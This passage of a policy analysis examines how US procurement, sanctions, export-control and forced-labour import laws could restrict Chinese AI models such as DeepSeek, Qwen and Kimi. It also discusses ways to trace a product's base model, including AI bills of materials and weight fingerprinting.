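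Whether the order covers a distilled model depends largely on who made it. DeepSeek itself published smaller models, based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, that it had trained on R1's answers. Those are DeepSeek products, so the order bans them whatever the disputed phrase means. An American company that trained its own model on R1's answers did use a running copy of DeepSeek in development, which fits the phrase literally, but its product contains no DeepSeek weights and sends nothing to DeepSeek. Researchers have also put R1's answers into public training datasets, so a company could have used them unknowingly. Whether anyone could prove that a model was trained on R1's answers is a separate problem.

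The broad reading is unworkable for the payroll program. If one programmer had asked DeepSeek for a sorting routine, the whole program could not be sold to civilian agencies, and an inspector could not tell from the finished code that she had used it. DHS is very unlikely to have intended that. The contract clause may still cover her use of DeepSeek, because it forbids using a banned product in performing the contract. Her use could be a breach if she wrote the routine for the agency under that contract, even if the code itself is allowed, but probably not if she wrote it earlier for a program on general sale. After an earlier order, the National Law Review noted that contractors were left to speculate about what counts as prohibited "use".

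Congress has drafted more carefully. A Senate bill defines its target as the DeepSeek application, or a successor, from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or a company that High Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That definition is fairly clear, but it would probably miss the search tool, since an American company makes it. The 2018 law against Huawei and ZTE has a more useful test, which is whether the banned equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of what the government buys. Applied to models, that test would cover the chat tool and the search tool but not the payroll program, and very likely not the assistant.

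### The Acronis order

The first order under the 2018 Act came a year before the DeepSeek order and was much easier to obey. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, from contracts involving the intelligence agencies and their most sensitive systems. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes the exclusion as indefinite. The order took effect on 11 July 2025, but the office did not post it on SAM.gov until 18 September. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* (2025) reproduces the entry, which also covers Acronis's subsidiaries and affiliates.

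The National Law Review advised contractors to check whether they did intelligence work and then whether they sold or used anything from Acronis. An IT department can answer the second question by listing installed programs, but that list would not show DeepSeek weights inside another company's product.

Both orders became public more than two months after they were issued. Contractors cannot practically comply with an order they cannot see, and during those months a company may sell an agency a product that the agency will have to remove.

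### Huawei, ZTE and the cost of waiting

Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorization act puts pressure on far more companies than the DeepSeek order does. Since August 2019 it has barred agencies from buying equipment or services that depend on Huawei or ZTE gear. Since August 2020 it has also barred them, with some exceptions, from contracting with any company that uses such gear, even if the gear is a router in the company's own office that has no connection to government work.

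Procurement law can control private commercial use in this way. A similar rule for DeepSeek would probably force Microsoft to choose between hosting R1 for private customers and selling to the government. Under the DHS order, it can do both as long as it keeps DeepSeek out of its federal work. Slashdot quotes a July 2026 CNBC report that the administration could consider broader procurement bans covering private companies that serve the government.

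Section 889 gave contractors no money to replace equipment, and a small rural carrier without federal business could ignore much of it. Congress therefore set up a separate programme to reimburse such carriers and gave it $1.9 billion in December 2020. Approved claims came to about $4.98 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission could pay only about 40% of each. Congress provided the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, twelve years after the House intelligence committee's warning. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites DJI, whose cheap Chinese drones had spread to police departments, farms and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

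The federal government moved faster against DeepSeek, but the DHS order still came 17 months after the state bans of February 2025. New York banned the app from state devices on 10 February, and Virginia became the third state to do so a day later, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). By July 2025, the US Navy, NASA and foreign governments including those of Australia and Taiwan had also moved to prohibit it, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

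Delay probably costs less money with models than it did with radios, since DoorDash expected to switch quickly. The larger problem is that the models become harder to find, because each month of delay gives companies time to build DeepSeek into more products. Officials can ban new purchases early at little expense, even before they decide whether to remove what is already in place. The 2018 Act allows this, since the council can recommend exclusion without removal.

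An early ban based on thin evidence also deprives agencies of an inexpensive tool. The case for acting early was stronger against DeepSeek's app than against its model weights running on American servers, and a ban could have treated the two differently.

### One customer, one company

The order does not bind private customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that it does not cover private computers or personal use and that third-party versions of DeepSeek will be hard to track. The order also does not stop attackers from using DeepSeek models. In late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite.

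The DHS order also names only one developer. Reuters reported that a federal website was running a model from Alibaba, and the order would not require the agency to replace it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, but the order does not cover Zhipu either. An agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and be no safer. To prevent this, DHS would need a new council recommendation for each developer.

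The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts, has been working on a broader approach. The draft clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) defines "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States". In October, GSA issued a version that contracting officers can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A preference for American systems would put Alibaba and Zhipu at a disadvantage without naming them. But the draft definition does not mention base models, so Anysphere could argue that it developed and produced Composer 2 in the United States, even though it started from Kimi.

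The federal government has so far used procurement law more forcefully against an American developer than against a Chinese one. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, one of them from the 2018 Act. GSA then removed Anthropic from its government-wide contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which is even broader than the ban in Section 889. The statute from the 2018 Act covers procurement decisions, including which subcontractors a contractor may use, but gives no obvious authority over a contractor's other business.

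The federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld Anthropic's removal from the department's supply chain, reading the Act broadly. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The ruling makes future orders easier to defend in court. It also means that this kind of law most threatens companies with large government business, while DeepSeek, which gives its weights away, loses very little.

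### The bills in Congress

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would replace bans on single companies with a ban on federal agencies buying or using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Officials would keep a public list of such systems and update it every 180 days, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* describes exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

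A list of models would soon be out of date because Chinese developers release new ones every few months. A list of developers would last longer because Moonshot, for example, would stay on it when Kimi K3 replaced K2.6. Neither list would settle the status of a product that an American company built on a covered model, so Congress would still have to write the definition that DHS left out.

Moolenaar, the bill's House sponsor and one of the two chairmen behind *Beijing's AI Playbook*, was still recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal systems in November 2026, 17 months after introducing the bill. Congress has gone further for the intelligence agencies. According to a summary by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, one provision prohibits the DeepSeek application and its successors on the agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors operate. The summary does not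 mention other Chinese developers. Section 889 passed as part of the annual defence bill, so the 2027 bill is an obvious place for the wider ban that the chairmen want.

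## Sanctions compliance as a precedent

Sanctions law binds every American company, while procurement law binds only those that want the government's business. The government leaves most sanctions enforcement to companies. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the names of sanctioned parties, and banks, shippers and software vendors refuse to deal with them. Just Security reports that in the summer of 2026, US officials floated an emergency declaration that would have used the same legal powers to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese AI models.

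### From a list of names to a ban

OFAC's main list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. Once a company is on it, no "US person" may deal with it or with any property in which it has an interest. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law along with their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A US person who holds a listed company's property must freeze it and report it to OFAC within 10 business days.

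Most US sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which gives presidents wide power over foreign transactions once they declare a national emergency. Civil liability is strict, so a company that buys from a listed supplier by mistake has still broken the law. Criminal penalties, which run to 20 years in prison, require a wilful violation. The United States Code's *Penalties* (2023) also makes it unlawful to cause a violation. A trading house in Dubai can cause one by paying a listed company in dollars, because an American bank will usually handle part of the payment.

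Under the 50 percent rule, OFAC treats a company as blocked if listed persons together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. Two listed shareholders with 30% and 25% are enough. In March 2026 OFAC issued guidance on sham transactions, which Alpert and Zhang, in *The 50% Rule Is Dead, Long Live the 50% Rule*, interpret as making the rule "a floor, not a ceiling", so that companies should also ask who really controls a counterparty. Extreme Networks, a networking company in North Carolina, paid $1,529,685 in October 2026 over nine sales to a company majority-owned by a sanctioned Russian arms maker, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 27, 2026* (2026), a post on a compliance blog.

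A rule for AI could copy the ownership test in sanctions law and treat a model as Chinese if it descends mainly from a Chinese one. But while companies record what percentage of their shares each owner holds, nobody can say what percentage of Cursor's Composer 2 comes from Kimi, a Chinese model.

To comply with sanctions, companies start by screening customers, suppliers and payments against OFAC's list with purchased software, and staff review the matches. In October 2026 Bank of America paid $11,662,930 to settle 475 apparent violations, on transactions worth about $14.8 million. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026) describes how they happened. The bank's payment system chose intermediary banks from a vendor's directory that included some OFAC had blocked. Analysts dismissed some screening alerts as false, and a rule meant to spare them repeat work then suppressed identical alerts.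 For five weeks in 2023 a vendor's error kept changes to OFAC's list out of the bank's screening file. These errors all occurred in matching names, a much easier task than finding out which base model a product contains.

The same day, two other Treasury agencies fined the bank $1.95 billion, mostly for failing to prevent and report money laundering, according to *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described financial institutions as "on the front lines". With fines that large, a bank would rather turn away a doubtful customer than argue about the customer's status.

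Small firms have the same duties as large ones. Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a California freight forwarder with about a dozen employees, told its staff to check names, addresses and phone numbers against the SDN List. It still shipped a machine from a sanctioned Chinese supplier without recognising the company, and paid $175,015 (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026).

Secondary sanctions can reach foreigners whose business has no connection with the United States. The US government can cut off a Turkish bank's access to dollars, or put the bank itself on the sanctions list, for serving an Iranian exchange house in lira, even though American law does not forbid that business. In November 2026, OFAC marked new entries "Subject to Secondary Sanctions" to warn such firms (*Iran-related Designations*, 2026). The threat works on anyone who needs access to dollars more than the listed customer's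 business. It would work on a European cloud company that hosts Kimi K3 for a fee, but much less well on someone who runs a copy at home.

### What the Entity List leaves alone

The Entity List is an export control, though news reports often treat it as a sanctions list. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* does so when it describes the plan to list Chinese labs. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules needs a licence, which Commerce usually refuses.

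Commerce added Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's military. The listing made it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips but left Americans free to run its models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

| What an American company might do | Zhipu on the Entity List, as now | Zhipu on the SDN List |
|---|---|---|
| Sell it chips or unpublished software | Needs a licence, which Commerce would probably refuse | Prohibited |
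| Pay it for a commercial licence | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Pay for its hosted service | Allowed, though sending it unpublished source code may need a licence | Prohibited |
| Download its published weights and run them | Allowed | Disputed |

The third row could apply to companies that don't expect it to. A programmer who pastes her employer's private code into Z.ai's chat page is arguably exporting software to a listed company, whereas she exports nothing if she runs GLM-5.2 on her employer's own servers.

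Just Security calls using export controls against imports a "puzzling idea." A company that only downloads a model does not violate an Entity List designation of the model's developer.

### The price of a free download

SDN sanctions do create a violation, and IEEPA sets the maximum civil penalty for each one at a fixed sum or twice the amount of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $250,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $377,700 by 15 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). That figure still applies because the government shutdown of autumn 2025 prevented officials from producing the price data for the next adjustment (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

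The penalty against Gracetown, a New York property manager, shows that small payments can lead to a large fine. Between April 2018 and May 2020, the company accepted 24 payments, totalling $31,250, on behalf of a company whose ultimate owner was the sanctioned Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska. Twice the value of a typical payment was about $2,600, so OFAC applied the fixed sum of $368,136 to each one. The maximum for the 24 violations was therefore $8,835,264, and late reporting added $71,094. OFAC (2025) fined Gracetown $7,139,305, about 228 times what it had received.

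If OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN List and the courts accepted that using Kimi K3 is a prohibited dealing, an American host that paid Moonshot $2 million for a licence would risk a $4 million penalty for that payment. A software company that downloaded the same weights for free would risk $377,700, because the maximum civil penalty is the greater of that amount and twice the value of the transaction. Its bank would also have no payment to stop.

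Whether $377,700 deters anyone depends on how OFAC counts. Say the company saves $1 million a year by using K3 in place of an American model, and puts its chance of being caught at 10%. A company that weighs only the money will stop if the expected fine exceeds the saving:

chance of detection × number of violations × $377,700 > $1,000,000

At 10%, that takes 27 violations in a year.

| What counts as one violation | Violations in a year | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% |
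|---|---|---|---|
| The download | 1 | $377,700 | $37,770 |
| Each month of use | 12 | $4,532,400 | $453,240 |
| Each sale to one of 100 customers | 100 | $37,770,000 | $3,777,000 |
| Each reply, at the 80,000 a day of Airbnb's Qwen assistant | 29.2 million | About $11 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |

Counting each download as a violation would deter almost nobody, and no court would accept counting each reply. Sales are the most defensible unit because each has a date, a price and a buyer, but counting them would change the offence to selling a product built on K3. Each transaction could also be valued at the sale price instead of zero. A company that used K3 only for its own work, as many deployers do, would have no sales to count.

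These are maximums, and OFAC seldom imposes them. Its enforcement guidelines tie the penalty in ordinary cases to the value of the transaction. If a company reports its own violation, the starting point is half that value, which is zero for a free download. If it does not, the starting point is $1,000 for any transaction worth less than $1,000. Bank of America's settlement averaged about $24,600 per violation, although the maximum total penalty was at least $179 million. For a free download, the starting point would be the full $377,700 only if the case were "egregious."

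Gracetown's case was egregious partly because OFAC had warned it by certified mail. The Treasury could send similar warnings, at little cost, to companies it knew were running K3. It could also try to avoid a transaction value of zero, because the guidelines let OFAC use a transaction's market value, or the benefit to either side, if it cannot otherwise establish the amount. A penalty of twice the benefit would still deter only companies that expected to be caught more than half the time.

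Fines far larger than the transaction can also be challenged as unconstitutional. Gracetown sued in New York, arguing that its penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines and that it has a right to a jury, according to Arnold & Porter's *Gracetown, Inc. Challenges OFAC’s $7.1 Million Penalty in Court* (2026). The case was pending in February 2026. If the jury argument succeeds, the Treasury would have to prove contested cases to jurors, who may see little harm in a free download.

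Large companies would probably comply with sanctions on a model's developer even if they could still get the model. Knowingly using it could expose managers to prosecution, and lenders and auditors would ask about it. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described how vague official warnings could have a similar effect: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," The Decoder quotes him as saying. Ball also warned that frightening the big cloud providers would push startups to "sketchier" ones.

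### The exemption for informational materials

The fourth row of the table above is marked "disputed" partly because Congress barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption* quotes the statute's examples, which include publications, films, compact disks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. Congress added the exemption in 1988 and extended it in 1994 to every "format or medium of transmission".

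A published weights file is information that people import by downloading it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lists CD-ROMs among the informational materials it exempts, which suggests that Congress did not mean to leave out everything a computer reads. In 2020 the government argued that its restrictions on TikTok regulated business dealings and affected speech only incidentally. Judges rejected that argument because the Act also forbids indirect regulation of exempt materials. Lawyers for a company running K3 would rely on those rulings.

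The government would answer that people download K3's weights to run them, not to read them. The Treasury's definition of exempt information, in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, also excludes some controlled technology, but only if it is "not publicly available". That condition helps the government's argument about Claude but hurts its argument about K3, whose weights are public. Other OFAC rules deny the exemption to information that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and to work that substantially alters or improves existing information. Those rules would probably let the Treasury forbid companies from commissioning a custom version from Moonshot or paying for K3's answers through Moonshot's hosted service. The Treasury would have the most trouble blocking the finished weights, which are what most American users want.

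The exemption limits presidents, but Congress can still pass a separate law, as it did in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok. Such a law would have to satisfy the First Amendment but not IEEPA.

### Tornado Cash

The Treasury has already tried to sanction published code. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many users' cryptocurrency deposits so that observers cannot match withdrawals to deposits. OFAC put it on the SDN List in August 2022, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Americans could no longer lawfully use it, even to keep their finances private. Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

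IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest, so the case depended on whether the programs were property. The Treasury relied on its regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". It argued that the programs, known as smart contracts, were contracts offered to anyone who wanted to use them, and that the organisation behind Tornado Cash profited from their use. A trial judge agreed in 2023.

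In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reversed that decision. In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers had made it impossible for anyone to alter or delete the main programs, or to stop others from using them. The judges reasoned that the programs were not property, because property can be owned and an owner can keep others out. They found no contract, because there was no other party, and no service, because the code was a tool that ran without human effort. They also observed that the North Koreans could still use the programs despite the sanctions. They held that Congress would have to close any gap in the law.

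The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025 and argued that the case was over, but the trial court still barred the department from enforcing the designation again. Prosecutors had more success against Roman Storm, one of the developers, whom a New York jury convicted in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charge of conspiring to violate sanctions.

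Weights copied to thousands of hard drives resemble unchangeable code, because Moonshot cannot recall K3 or stop anyone from running it, and the people who run it need nothing more from the company. But unlike Tornado Cash's developers, Moonshot has kept its claims by publishing K3 under a licence. The Treasury could argue that the licence is a contract and that Moonshot's rights under it are an interest in property, since OFAC counts intangible assets as property in its published guidance. That argument is fairly strong against a host that has signed with Moonshot. It is weaker against a company that took GLM-5.2 under terms that impose almost no obligations, and courts have not settled whether anyone can own copyright in weights. Judges outside those three states may also decline to follow *Van Loon*.

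### Huawei's Ascend chips

The US government came closer to policing use in May 2025, through export law. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced guidance on Ascend, the AI chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. The announcement warned that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Commerce soon removed those words but kept the same legal theory.

US export rules cover some foreign products if their makers used American software or equipment, and Huawei is on the Entity List. The Commerce Department presumed that three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, were designed with American software or made with American equipment, probably without the required licence. A separate rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store or use an item covered by US export rules while knowing that someone has violated those rules in connection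 with it. Together, these rules mean that a data centre in Kuala Lumpur could violate US export rules by using one of these chips, even if the chip never passed through the United States.

Unlike sanctions, the prohibition requires knowledge, which includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. By publishing its presumption, Commerce made it difficult for companies to claim they didn't know. It exempted companies that obtain a chip only to test it. The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, which can be a substantial fine because chips are expensive. A week after the announcement, a Malaysian deputy minister said that a national AI project would use 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement within days. Nobody has shown that the guidance caused the withdrawal, but the government evidently saw a disadvantage in being associated with the chips.

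China's commerce ministry called the guidance unilateral bullying and warned that anyone who carried it out, or helped to, might violate Chinese law. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows Chinese companies to sue those who implement foreign measures against them. A multinational with offices in both countries could therefore face penalties from one government for obeying the other.

The theory would be hard to extend to open-weight models. It depends on an item that falls under US export rules, and published weights generally do not. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 controlled some model weights but not published ones, and Commerce announced in the same statement as the Ascend guidance that it would rescind the rule. The guidance also doesn't cover a model just because it was trained on Ascend chips. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image,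 entirely on Huawei hardware. An American company that runs GLM-Image on Nvidia chips uses nothing the guidance covers.

### Sanctions for distillation

Some members of Congress want to penalise the labs for how they obtained their training data. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga circulated a draft bill that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models through mass queries, and to consider putting them on the Entity List or using IEEPA against them, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports similar legislation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and Entity List action to give American developers more time to make their models safe.

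An Entity List designation would do little to stop distillation, because the labs allegedly use false accounts to hide who they are. It is also unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export, a question Khawam raises about the June order against Anthropic. Developers can act faster on their own servers. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped them extract Claude's reasoning.

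SDN sanctions would hurt more. Moonshot could no longer sell licences to American hosts, and its investors and suppliers would have to choose between doing business with it and keeping access to the dollar. Alibaba would be harder to sanction because its shares trade in New York, and blocking it would harm American shareholders and merchants who have nothing to do with Qwen. It is therefore one of the companies least likely to face full sanctions, even though its models are the ones American businesses have adopted most widely.

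A narrower statute, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, already punishes significant theft of trade secrets. The United States used it in October 2026 to sanction five Chinese entities. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the available penalties, which include a block on property, with an exception for importing goods, and limits on loans, currency dealing, bank transfers and investment. One of the five entities, the startup programme MiraclePlus, had taken a stake in a company founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted Ding of stealing Google's AI secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), though a judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges.

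No such verdict exists against Moonshot or Alibaba. The ordinary answers that Anthropic sells to millions of customers are also hard to call secrets. The hidden reasoning behind those answers fits the statute better, and a case based on it would at least involve a specific alleged theft. Neither kind of sanction would automatically bar an American company from running weights it already has.

China responded to the sanctions threat before the United States had sanctioned any lab. On 27 July its commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The accusation matters for drafting because a general ban on distillation would expose American developers too, while Huizenga's covers only China and Russia. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" if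 the United States acted. After the October sanctions and the order removing Chinese AI from federal agencies, it repeated the warning but also asked Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue, Xinhua reported. It did not specify the measures, so American companies with Chinese customers have to guess what consequences they might face for complying with a future US ban.

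## Forced-labour import law and the tracing of a product's base model

Under sanctions law and the DeepSeek order, the government has to show that a company dealt with a banned supplier. American customs law instead requires importers of goods from Xinjiang, in western China, to prove that nobody was forced to make them. The Chinese government has put Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities there into forced-labour programmes.

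### The presumption

Since 1930, the United States has banned imports made with forced labour, but customs officers normally have to build a case against particular goods. They need reasonable suspicion to hold a shipment and probable cause to seize one. Evidence from Xinjiang was hard to get because workers there cannot speak freely to outsiders and several auditing firms stopped inspecting its factories in 2020.

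The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117-78*, 2021) requires customs to apply a rebuttable presumption that goods involve forced labour if they were made "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, wherever its factory is. The Act sets no minimum share, so a shirt sewn in Vietnam is covered if some of its cotton grew in Xinjiang. Customs must refuse such goods unless the importer has followed official guidance on tracing, answered every question from customs, and shown by "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour was involved. That standard is higher than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases. Customs must also publish a report on each exception it grants.

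McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026), in *New Compliance Tools*, explain the guidance that customs issued in June 2026. If officers only suspect a link to Xinjiang or a listed company, the importer can either try to show that its supply chain has no such link or concede the link and try to rebut the presumption. It has 30 days to respond, which extensions can bring to 90, according to Green Worldwide Shipping's *CBP Releases New Forced Labor Enforcement Guidance for Importers*. If customs has already established the link, it refuses the goods, and the importer has 180 days to export them, destroy them or protest.

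The importer's file should contain purchase orders, invoices, bills of materials, and production and transport records from every supplier back to the raw material. Affidavits and redacted or untranslated documents are unlikely to satisfy customs, and missing records from one supplier can defeat a request for an exception. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain* warns that an importer that never checked its suppliers may have breached a separate duty of reasonable care.

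Under this design, the state does not have to inspect the foreign factory. The importer chooses its suppliers and can make records a condition of buying. If nobody can produce the records, the goods stay out, so uncertainty about how they were made counts against the importer.

The list makes the presumption easier to apply, because officers can look for a company's name without tracing its materials. It has had 190 entries since the Department of Homeland Security added three Chinese genomics companies, including BGI Genomics, on 29 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). The department's main finding was that the three companies help the Xinjiang authorities run mass surveillance. A list that Congress created to stop forced labour can therefore grow to cover other wrongs, and companies would have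 to expect the same of a list of AI models.

### What customs has stopped

McAllister and colleagues count 17,651 shipments that customs detained under the Act from October 2024 to April 2026. Customs refused entry to 10,959 (62%) and had either released the rest or not yet ruled on them. The detained goods were worth $294.76 million, and electronics made up 61% of that value.

Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports about 7,325 stopped shipments for the 2025 fiscal year, of which customs released fewer than 500, or about 6.5%. The two counts probably use different units. Customs now counts each import transaction as a shipment and no longer updates its older figures, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update*.

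A refusal does not show that anyone was forced to work. The average detained shipment was worth less than $17,000, and a complete, translated set of records can easily cost more than that, so some importers presumably give up. Nor does a release show that the goods were free of forced labour, since the importer may have shown only that the Act did not apply. The public figures do not separate these importers from those who rebutted the presumption.

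Enforcement has also varied widely while the law stayed the same, and the presumption has no effect on goods that customs does not stop. Customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, which reports speculation that tariff work had taken priority. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Congressional Inquiry Concerning UFLPA Enforcement* (2026) recounts a complaint by members of Congress that customs stopped fewer than a quarter as many shipments between April and August 2025 as in the previous five months.

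### Cotton in the finished product

Xinjiang cotton can reach American shops after mills elsewhere have spun it, blended it with other cotton and sewn it into clothes. The testing companies Stratum Reservoir and Applied DNA Sciences reported in 2024 that 19% of 822 cotton products from American and international retailers contained traces of Xinjiang cotton. More than half of these products had labels listing only the United States as the cotton's origin. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that tests had found banned cotton in some Labubu dolls, a popular Chinese toy (reprinted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

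Customs can check an origin claim by measuring isotopes, variants of chemical elements whose proportions in a plant depend partly on local water and soil. But officers can test only the goods they stop, which are a small share of imports. Lawmakers in the U.S. Congress (2024) noted that customs had detained $43 million of textiles, clothing and footwear in the Act's first 15 months or so, while the country imported $184 billion of these goods in 2022. Eight lawmakers have since asked the department how it handles Chinese components that factories in third countries process or assemble, according to IANS's *US lawmakers escalate pressure on DHS over Xinjiang-linked forced‑labour imports* (2026).

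Some manufacturers have complied while still sourcing from Xinjiang. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found in 2023 that several solar companies kept one supply chain free of Xinjiang material for American buyers and another for everyone else. This does little for the workers, but if the aim were to protect American users from a flawed AI model, a separate American version of the product would do so.

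### Records an integrator could produce

Suppose Congress listed Alibaba's Qwen models and presumed that any AI product descended from one until its seller proved otherwise. An integrator would have to document the chain of models its product came from, much as an importer documents where a shirt came from.

| An importer's evidence | An integrator's counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders and invoices | Download records and the model's licence | A free download leaves no invoice, and a company could show the wrong licence |
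| Bill of materials | AI bill of materials | The supplier writes it |
| Factory production records | Training logs and computing bills | Some small companies keep few |
| Isotope test | Lineage test | Error rates, especially after distillation |

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 99.6% had a model card, a page on which the developer describes the model, and 85% had an explicit licence. However, developers rarely disclosed in any standard way that they had trained on another model's outputs. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Listing Qwen alone would affect 19.2% of the 500 models.

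A licence can help prove a model's lineage. The Apache licence, which covers most Qwen models, requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to include the licence and keep the original notices. A company that only runs the model on its own servers does not distribute a copy, so its customers may never see the licence.

An AI bill of materials, which the House Homeland Security Committee wants the government to promote, would put this information in one place. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used software inventory formats, already have fields for AI models and training data. An entry can include a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so an inspector can confirm that the listed file is the one in use. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so an inspector cannot use it to trace a modified model to its source.

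Such an inventory would be useful even without a presumption. Tse and colleagues observe that a fix for a flaw in an open-weight model reaches only the downstream developers who choose to adopt it. With an inventory, a hospital could at least tell whether a product it uses is built on the flawed model, and so whether it needs to ask if the fix has been applied.

Computing bills are probably the best evidence that a company trained its own model, because training a large model from scratch takes far more computing than fine-tuning one. A startup that claims to have trained a 70-billion-parameter model but can show only a week's rent for a few processors almost certainly began with someone else's weights. Customs makes a similar comparison when it checks whether a mill bought enough cotton to make what it sold.

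### Comparing weights

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and usually changes them only slightly, so two models with a common ancestor have much more similar weights than two models that were each trained from scratch.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues turned this into a test in *AWM: Accurate Weight-Matrix Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2025). Their program matches the corresponding parts of two models and scores how similar they are. They tried it on 60 related pairs and 90 unrelated ones, and it classified all 150 correctly. The related models had been heavily changed, including by fine-tuning, long further training on new text, and pruning, which removes part of a model. The program took less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

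A perfect score on 90 unrelated pairs is weak evidence about rare errors. A test that wrongly matched 3.3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistake in 90 attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 unrelated pairs without an error.

Such tests already cause public disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied building on another company's model and said it had trained Pangu on its own Ascend chips. An accuser would ordinarily have to prove that 0.927 is too high for coincidence, but under a presumption Huawei would have to produce its training records.

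Weight comparison suits a presumption well because a company that has to clear itself has a reason to show a laboratory, in confidence, the weights it would normally keep secret. The listed open-weight models are public, so the laboratory needs no help from Alibaba or Moonshot. An integrator that only sends requests to someone else's hosted model has no weights to show, so its supplier would have to take the test.

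### Testing from the outside

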